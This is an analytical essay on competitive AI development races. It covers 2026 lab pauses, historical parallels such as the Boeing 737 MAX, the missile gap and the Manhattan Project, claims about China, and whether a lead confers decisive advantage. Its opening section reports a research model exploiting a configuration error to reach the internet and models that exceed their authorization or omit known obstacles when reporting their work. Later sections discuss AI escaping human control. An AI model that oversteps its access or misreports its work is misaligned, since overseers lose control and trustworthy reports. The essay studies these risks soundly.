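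In September OpenAI paused again, suspending the training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late that month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

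The shelved release is the clearest case of restraint in the record. OpenAI gave up a product that was close to release because of faults it had found in the model, rather than harm the model had done. Customers waited nearly two months for the replacement, the same delay that Alder and Birch could not risk in the example of the two companies. But OpenAI was in an easier position than they were, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and lost only the benefit of an upgrade, not its place in the market. A scandal over a model that exceeded its instructions would also have done OpenAI far more damage than usual after the events of that summer.

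Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the August pauses but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, not delaying the release of a finished model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal in a September essay.

### Since October

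OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, a rival that wanted to stay cautious for as long as OpenAI did would have had to guess whether OpenAI's pause was over.

On 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. There is no evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety step to release it then, though the timing is suspicious. It is less certain that two months had been enough to fix the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests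 of alignment, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds close to one of the faults in GPT-6.1. However, the report's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

The next day, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements, among them stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, "slow the pace of model releases". The requirements go further than the ad hoc slowing that Adler complained about, because they apply to every model, whether or not there has been a scandal. But OpenAI wrote them itself and can rewrite them, as it did in 2025.

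More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that the companies were considering whether to withhold some future models from release or stop training even more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the Axios story, reports that the unreleased models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control. Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of pretraining, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen security. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI released another version of a GPT-6.2 model the day before the story appeared.

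Keeping a model in the laboratory protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it does not necessarily slow the race. If the model is good at AI research, its makers can use it to build the next one without their customers knowing. Anthropic itself has warned, according to Exame, that withholding a system does not remove the risks. Postponing a stage of training is better evidence that a company is slowing down, and Anthropic does not appear to have done that in response to one particular accident.

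In 2026, AI companies slowed down for days or weeks at a time, mostly after something had gone wrong and when their main rival was in similar trouble. This is evidence against a simple version of the 2018 warning, in which competitors cannot slow down at all. But no leading developer is yet known to have stopped for half a year while a competitor without such trouble carried on.

Some Chinese developers have also become more open about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published 81 pages on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to examine whether one of its models could escape human control. Moonshot also reduced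 the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks, even though the company was behind the American leaders and might have wanted to keep every capability. Thorbecke attributes these changes to debates abroad and pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. If she is right, these companies were partly preparing for regulation, so their actions are not evidence that competitors become careful by themselves.

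### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

AI companies have short histories and reveal little about their decisions. In one aviation case, however, investigators with legal powers read a company's emails. In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of an 18-month inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people.

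In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular plane with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. When American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, turned to Airbus for a large order in 2011, Boeing chose the quicker option of putting bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some situations. Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push it down again. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor, and in both crashes a false reading made it force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

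The committee's staff listed production pressure first among their main themes and attributed it to competition with the A320neo. Boeing had promised customers that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training. Skipping this safety step would save the airlines money. Boeing had also agreed to take $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required the training. In 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

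Other explanations are plausible too. Critics blame a habit at Boeing of putting costs before engineering, which began before the A320neo. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. But the promise about training makes most sense if airlines could buy from a competitor, because a company without one could have let its customers pay for the simulators. The MAX meets all three conditions better than any of the AI cases, perhaps because nobody has yet searched an AI company's files as thoroughly.

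The Boeing case also provides some evidence on whether pressure makes people too optimistic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and react within about four seconds. It kept that assumption even though one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Its managers seem to have believed the estimate that suited the schedule, rather than knowingly trading lives for sales, since the crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than training pilots would have.

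Yet airlines and manufacturers competed throughout the decades when flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Between those two periods, Airbus grew from nothing into Boeing's equal, and in 1978 the United States freed its airlines to compete on fares and routes.

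Better engines and instruments explain part of this improvement, but regulators made sure that everyone adopted them. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An airline that bought the device alone would have had higher costs and little to advertise, but the order made all of them pay at once, so none fell behind. Independent investigators also publish the causes of crashes, so every company can learn from a competitor's accident. If AI developers needed the equivalent of an aircraft's certificate, they could not sell a model that failed to get one, but in 2026 they mostly decided for themselves when a model was ready.

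Liability has worked alongside regulation. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, an airline must compensate the families of dead passengers up to a fixed amount even if it was not at fault, and usually more unless it can prove that it was blameless. The victims are also the airline's customers, so much less of the harm falls on strangers than when an AI system helps someone attack a hospital. But payments to victims were probably a minor part of Boeing's losses on the MAX. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the families, to settle a criminal charge. It also settled private lawsuits, but its largest losses came from the order that grounded the MAX for 20 months. A company weighing the risk of an accident will therefore probably think more about regulators stopping its sales than about the courts.

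That power is only useful if the regulator is willing to use it early. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying for four months, until the second crash.

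## How talk of a race can bring one about

Boeing could see what Airbus was selling and who was buying it. A government worried about another state's AI programme usually knows much less, and some of what it hears comes from people who want money or favours from it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that talk of a race could do harm by itself, at worst by starting a race that neither side had intended.

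### From a claim to a race

Between two states, A and B, this would happen in four steps:

1. Someone in A claims that B is racing.
2. A's government responds, for instance by spending more, dropping safety rules or refusing to sell B technology.
3. B's government sees the response and has to guess the reason for it. It may conclude that A wants to dominate.
4. B responds in kind, which makes the original claim true.

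In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which makes depositors withdraw their money until the bank fails.

A small rumour can be enough to start a race. In an assurance game with payoffs from 1 to 4, player A takes care as long as it thinks player B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose A puts the chance at 60 per cent, and then an alarming speech lowers its estimate to 45. Taking care is now worth 2.35 to A on average and racing 2.45, so A races. B's best reply is to race too, which A takes as confirmation that the speech was right. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

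Each step may also fail to lead to the next. A's government might ignore the claim, or respond with something that does not threaten B, such as safety research. B might see the response as domestic politics, or lack the means to answer it. If each of the last three steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, a claim would lead to a race only about a third of the time. Proof that people talk about a race therefore establishes only the first step.

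### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. The next year American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Politicians and newspapers called the expected American shortfall a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

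In September 1961, US intelligence agencies used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had several times as many.

Kennedy asked Congress for more money for missiles in March 1961, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and hundreds of Polaris missiles in submarines. The Soviet Union, now far behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built so many at home that around 1970 it overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles. McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

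All four steps are present here, but the last is the hardest to attribute to the false claim. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including its humiliation over Cuba, and a superpower was unlikely to stop at four launchers. The Americans had also begun work on Polaris before Sputnik. The false claim of a missile gap probably made an existing race bigger and faster rather than starting one.

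### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to completing one.

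The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because he thought the reason for the work was gone, but his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. The United States was still fighting Japan, it had already spent most of the project's $2 billion, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

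In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. They had done so as a precaution against Germany, but Flyorov took their silence as a sign of a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The silence did not cause the Soviet project, though. Stalin also had better evidence from his spies, and he ordered an all-out effort only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

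Unlike the claims of a missile gap, the warning of 1939 was neither careless nor self-interested, but it still set off a project that continued after the reason for it was gone. The same could happen with AI. If the US government became certain that China was not trying to build superintelligence, American developers would still be competing with one another.

### Who said that China was racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since returned to the question he raised with Cave. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. His conclusion, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors then traced who had used it and for what. One of them summarised their findings in the 2026 Transformer article on Silicon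 Valley and Washington, from which most of these cases come:

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | No heavy restrictions on technology such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment |
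| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity |
| 2024 | A website paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of a California safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules |

Altman told officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

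People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wants looser ones. Both argue that their policy would help America win. People seem to have used the race more to sell policies than to choose them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

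Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". It cites the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who faced local opposition to a huge data centre he planned in Utah and told CNN that anyone who wanted China to lead should stop building data centres. O'Leary had an interest in saying so, but he could still be right about China. Rendall and colleagues think some people who tell the story of an AI race believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

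California's SB 1047 would have been the first law in the United States to make companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. A website opposing the bill urged Californians to tell their legislators that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Companies had also lobbied him on other grounds. The campaign is good evidence that opponents of safety rules used the race as an argument, but it only weakly suggests that the argument killed the bill.

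The argument was common in both parties in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying much the same. Cruz also argued that beating China should come before regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Officials sometimes cited the race to justify decisions already made. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that startled American investors. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, later cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right. But Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign, so R1 could not have been the reason.

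In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed out that the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is just one remark, retold by an American, but it describes the third step of the mechanism as seen from China, where the plan weakened the people who might have kept the country from responding in kind.

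### What China's plans contain

China's State Council published its AI+ initiative in August 2025. Transformer describes it as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and notes that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, government and daily life, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI-equipped devices and agents by 2030. In the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is vague compared with the 2017 plan, which gave dates and sums of money.

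The Chinese term adds to the uncertainty, because it can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI that is useful for many tasks. China's Politburo, the party's top leadership, first used it in the spring of 2023. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI and said the latter was in its early stages, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from 2025 between a believer and a sceptic. When the industry ministry then offered money for general AI, the projects included data centres with just 1,024 processors, about one per cent of the size of the largest American clusters.

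Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, argue in The Wire China that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. According to Rendall and colleagues, neither the United States nor China yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

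China has responded to American policy. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how American concern about the misuse of AI in general became concern about China in 2021 and 2022, and then led to export controls. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in these controls and China's escalating reply. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) argues that restrictions on chips were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. So there is some evidence for the fourth step, but the observable response is a push for self-sufficiency in chips rather than a dash for AGI. Even that push has other causes, since China set up its first large chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls.

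### Opinion polls and an experiment

In Pew Research Center's July survey, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, although many were unsure. Most experts put the United States ahead. As in 1960, much of the public believes the country is behind in a contest it is probably leading. The survey also found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

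Polls cannot show whether talk of a race produces such views. An experiment can, at least in part. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans, whom they divided at random into four groups. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. Each of the others also read one short news article:

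- The nationalist article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior national security official.
- The risk article warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

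On average, people weakly agreed with both. The articles changed little, with one exception. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the part of the Center for the Governance of AI's study that deals with China, reports that the risk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Respondents answered on a scale, so this doesn't mean that 27 per cent of them changed sides. The common humanity article gave the same warning but had no comparable effect, so the messenger or the wording must have mattered.

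The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for military AI, which counts against the idea that a little patriotic talk easily increases public support for it. But the group that read no article had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment only compared different messages about a race. To test the effect of telling people that there is one, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read about AI with no mention of a race.

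People also did not treat arming and cooperating as alternatives. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation between support for the two of only −0.05 overall and −0.12 among readers of the risk article. It would have been well below zero if people who favoured one had tended to oppose the other. A government could therefore find public support for either policy, or for both at once. The experiment did not measure how officials react, although the mechanism depends much more on them than on the public.

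### The case that China really is racing

Chinese developers talk about AGI far less cautiously than their government does in its documents. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, speaks of aiming to lead the world. Eddie Wu of Alibaba calls AGI the company's ultimate goal, and early in 2025 he committed more than $52 billion over three years to computing. ChinaTalk collected these statements, which are the developers' own and not Washington's account of what they want.

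The Chinese state may also be more committed to AGI than the AI+ initiative suggests. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, write that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". In their view, China is spreading AI through its economy while also backing several routes to AGI, including large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If they are right, anyone who looks only for giant data centres, which are central to the American approach, could miss that China is racing too.

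Public documents also don't settle what a government wants. A state trying to reach AGI first would have good reason to keep quiet to avoid alarming the Americans. And China's clusters may be small because it cannot buy enough of the best chips. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among many small data centres, which suggests that it lacks conviction as well as chips. The piece sides with the sceptic, mainly because it found no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon, but it was written in early 2025 and warns that this could change.

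Chinese companies' frequent model releases show that they are in a hurry, which fits a race but also fits ordinary competition for customers. The ten Chinese companies in Nikkei's count for September 2026 released more models than the five American developers in NDTV's, but fewer per company (1.6 against at least two). The two counts also may not include the same kinds of update.

If the claim is true, though, the people who make it have done nothing wrong, whatever follows. In the 1930s Winston Churchill warned that Germany was rearming. His figures for German aircraft were often too high, but Germany was rearming, and Britain would have been in greater danger if it had kept quiet to avoid provoking a race. People should likewise speak up if they think China will build a dominant AI system unless America does.

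This is right about descriptions, such as "Moonshot wants to build AGI", but not about everything people say about the race. The opening line of the Action Plan mostly states what the United States is trying to do. When a government announces that it is racing for global dominance, it is making a decision public, and its rival can reasonably treat it as a decision. An accurate report that several Chinese companies want AGI, while their government seems more interested in factories and hospitals, would give Washington less reason to hurry than that line gives Beijing.

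### Cause or report?

A story that causes a race and a story that reports one can look identical once both sides are racing. They should differ in these respects:

| What to check | If the talk reports a race | If the talk causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The rival speeds up before the talk | The rival speeds up after the response to the talk |
| The rival's internal reasons | Its own ambitions | The other side's words and policies |
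| New evidence about the rival | The talk changes with it | The talk stays the same |
| An easing of pressure | The rival carries on | The rival slows down |

The timing is mixed evidence for the idea that talk of a race caused one. American alarm began after China's 2017 plan, so at that stage it partly described something already happening. But the State Council justified the plan by noting that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategic priority. The Politburo first mentioned general AI about five months after ChatGPT was released. An American product may have done more to interest China's leaders in AGI than anything American politicians said, and it would have done so even if nobody had used the word "race".

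The reasons officials give each other would be better evidence than their public statements, because governments, like companies, can publicly blame a rival for something they wanted to do anyway. If Chinese archives showed planners citing the Action Plan to get money for AGI or to defeat a safety rule, that would be strong evidence that talk of a race had contributed to one. So far there is only the remark from Shanghai.

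There is more evidence on how race talk responds to new facts, and it favours the critics. Under President Biden, the goal of the race was AGI. The Trump administration was less sure of that goal. One of its advisers, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. But the administration still spoke of a race, which David Sacks said America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". A kinder reading is that officials changed their minds about which race mattered. There may well be more than one, since Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts several Chinese races with an American obsession with AGI. Even so, officials kept talking about a race after its goal had completely changed.

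ChinaTalk said in advance what evidence would change its view of China, which few others in this dispute have done. The evidence would be the Chinese government or large investors starting to concentrate their resources and changing their tone in public. If that happened soon after a hostile American move, it would support the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling, especially if Chinese officials had been discussing that move among themselves.

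The United States could learn whether China is reacting to it by easing off and watching what China does. It has already loosened some controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either. But chip sales are a poor test because they reduce the pressure on Chinese developers while also giving them more to race with. If China then sped up, it would still be unclear whether it had been reacting to the United States or would have raced anyway. Changing only the rhetoric, such as the opening line of the Action Plan, would be a cleaner test and would require giving up almost nothing.

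## What winning the race would bring

President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", leaves open what the winner would get. The case for racing depends heavily on whether the first developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power over every rival. A few years of strong exports would hardly justify rushing a technology that might escape human control, but lasting power might, at least to a government that expected a hostile state to take that power otherwise.

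### What the first developer would need

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* quotes a definition that requires the advantage to be large enough for "complete world domination". Even a monopoly on a terrible weapon can fall short of that. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union brought most of eastern Europe under its control in those years.

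AI would give its first developer a decisive advantage only under these conditions:

- Capability jumps sharply, so that a lead of a few months makes a great difference.
- The lead lasts until its holder has turned it into power over rivals.
- The holder controls the system it has built.

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI began to improve itself and capability doubled every two months, the same six-month lead would make the system eight times as capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI at level 30 on a numbered scale might dominate a rival stuck at level 15, even if no single step up the scale would be enough for dominance.

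Katzke and Futerman point out that the jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that could still destroy the winner's cities would not have to obey. Some analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines or enable missile defences to stop every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

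Turning a lead into power takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons, such as drones, and that the robots that might build them quickly are improving rather slowly. If so, a six-month lead could run out before the factories were ready.

The three conditions for a decisive advantage are not independent, because a sharper jump makes a lead more valuable and also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. If they were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of a decisive advantage would be one in eight.

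### The case for trying to win

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for trying to win the AI race. According to a course page from Aalborg University, he had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him that April, after he raised security concerns.

He argues that superintelligence will bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that China could build it too. A dictatorship that got there first might make its rule permanent. "The free world's very survival will be at stake," he writes. On this view, democracies race to keep a dictatorship from getting there first. If somebody is going to hold that much power, an elected government with courts and a free press is the least bad candidate.

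Aschenbrenner sees the danger of superintelligence as another reason to be ahead. In the chapter summaries reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, he calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend part of it on extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. A lead of a year or two might allow this, but a month or two would leave little room. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

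Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed what he called an entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would stay ahead by securing its own supply of chips and limiting its adversaries' access to them. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

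Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund, which manages more than $1.5 billion according to Aalborg University, so he now has a financial stake in his forecast. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the development of AI. This fits his earlier strategy, since a coalition that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out two further arguments for developing AI quickly, then reject them. The first is that advanced AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so people lose out with every year of delay. The second is that safety researchers may need powerful AI, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too.

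### Spending a lead on safety

Formal models give some support to the idea that the leader in a race would be careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. A state that is far enough ahead pauses even if its rival races. But a rival that does not fear a catastrophe enough races anyway, and the leader's caution improves the rival's chance of overtaking it.

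Each month of a lead can also be used only once. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of China, within Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine, and find three faults that each take three months to fix. Fixing two would leave them two months ahead, and fixing the third would put them a month behind.

Even if a country has the lead, the decision to stop may rest with a single company. OpenAI and Anthropic often release competing models within weeks of each other. If one of them stopped for three months, it could stay ahead of every Chinese developer and still fall behind the other. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of the work before superintelligence arrived. That could solve this problem, but only if the government wanted to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence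 would be aligned.

### A prize that leaks away

In a Lawfare essay arguing that the AI race isn't real, Arbel and Tokson doubt that any lead would last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Google had lost an earlier lead by publishing the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

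If leads are this short, the only way to win a military race for good is to use a lead to disable the rival permanently. Arbel and Tokson think that would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They object that politicians who talk about winning are not asking voters whether they want such a war.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, though, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson answer that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down, while AI advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. The distinction is fair, but AI needs advanced chips, so an advantage in computing power should last longer than an advantage in ideas.

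They also accept that AI that improves itself might give one side a durable lead. They expect diminishing returns, because with present methods each further gain in performance takes several times as much computing as the last, and because hardware and electricity will probably limit progress. But they concede that their argument fails if self-improvement alone produces exponential growth. If capability doubled every two months on both sides, a rival six months behind would remain one-eighth as capable for as long as the doubling continued.

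A developer could also prevent some leaks by not releasing its best system, since competitors cannot train a model on the answers of a system they have never used. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering withholding some models in late 2026. An unreleased system could still be stolen, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale whose top level keeps out the best-resourced states. Aschenbrenner was just as worried about theft, and complained that American laboratories were handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter". He concluded that they should tighten their security, whereas Arbel and Tokson conclude that developing AI faster mostly helps the other side.

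How much Chinese developers gain by following American ones is disputed. But if advances leak as much as Arbel and Tokson believe, America should have less to fear from coming second, since Chinese advances would leak to it too.

### Thin ice and wooden horses

A lasting lead would be worth little to a developer that could not control its system. In TIME in 2023, Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, someone else may sprint anyway and be less careful. Grace has since compared developers to cities hurrying to pull giant wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when the horses may hold soldiers instead of treasure, as at Troy.

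The two comparisons give different reasons for restraint. On the ice, one runner can drown everyone, so caution protects people only if Bob is cautious too. A Trojan horse is most dangerous to the city that brings it in, so a city has no reason to want one just because its enemy has one. An out-of-control superintelligence would probably pose both dangers, harming its maker first and then others.

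A supporter of racing could reply that Bob is already running, so standing still saves nobody if his sprint breaks the ice and lets him take the riches if it holds. Grace answers that people on the ice can talk, make promises and check whether others keep them. She also admits that the right choice depends on facts such as how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second and how much one more runner adds to the danger.

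Aschenbrenner would reply that engineers can learn to inspect the horse. The argument that safety research needs powerful AI matters most here. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They also draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable system it could handle safely. Much safety research measures the gap between the two, and these measurements are useful only if the developer can stop when the results are bad.

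OpenAI gave up only an upgrade when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that thought it was weeks away from a decisive advantage, with a rival close behind, would find it much harder to stop.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman named their argument after the Manhattan Project. They accept two assumptions behind calls for a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is also extremely dangerous.

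If the prize is that large, China has reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, perhaps by attacking data centres. The United States could avoid this in three cases, none of them attractive:

- China has not noticed what superintelligence could do. Then there is no Chinese project to race against.
- America keeps its project secret. The size of the data centres makes that unlikely.
- China expects to win. Then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

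Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American research, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

A system that could defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. The sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive advantage would leave engineers little time to learn to control the system, and they would have tested their methods only on much weaker ones. So meeting the first condition, a sudden jump, would make it harder to meet the third, keeping control.

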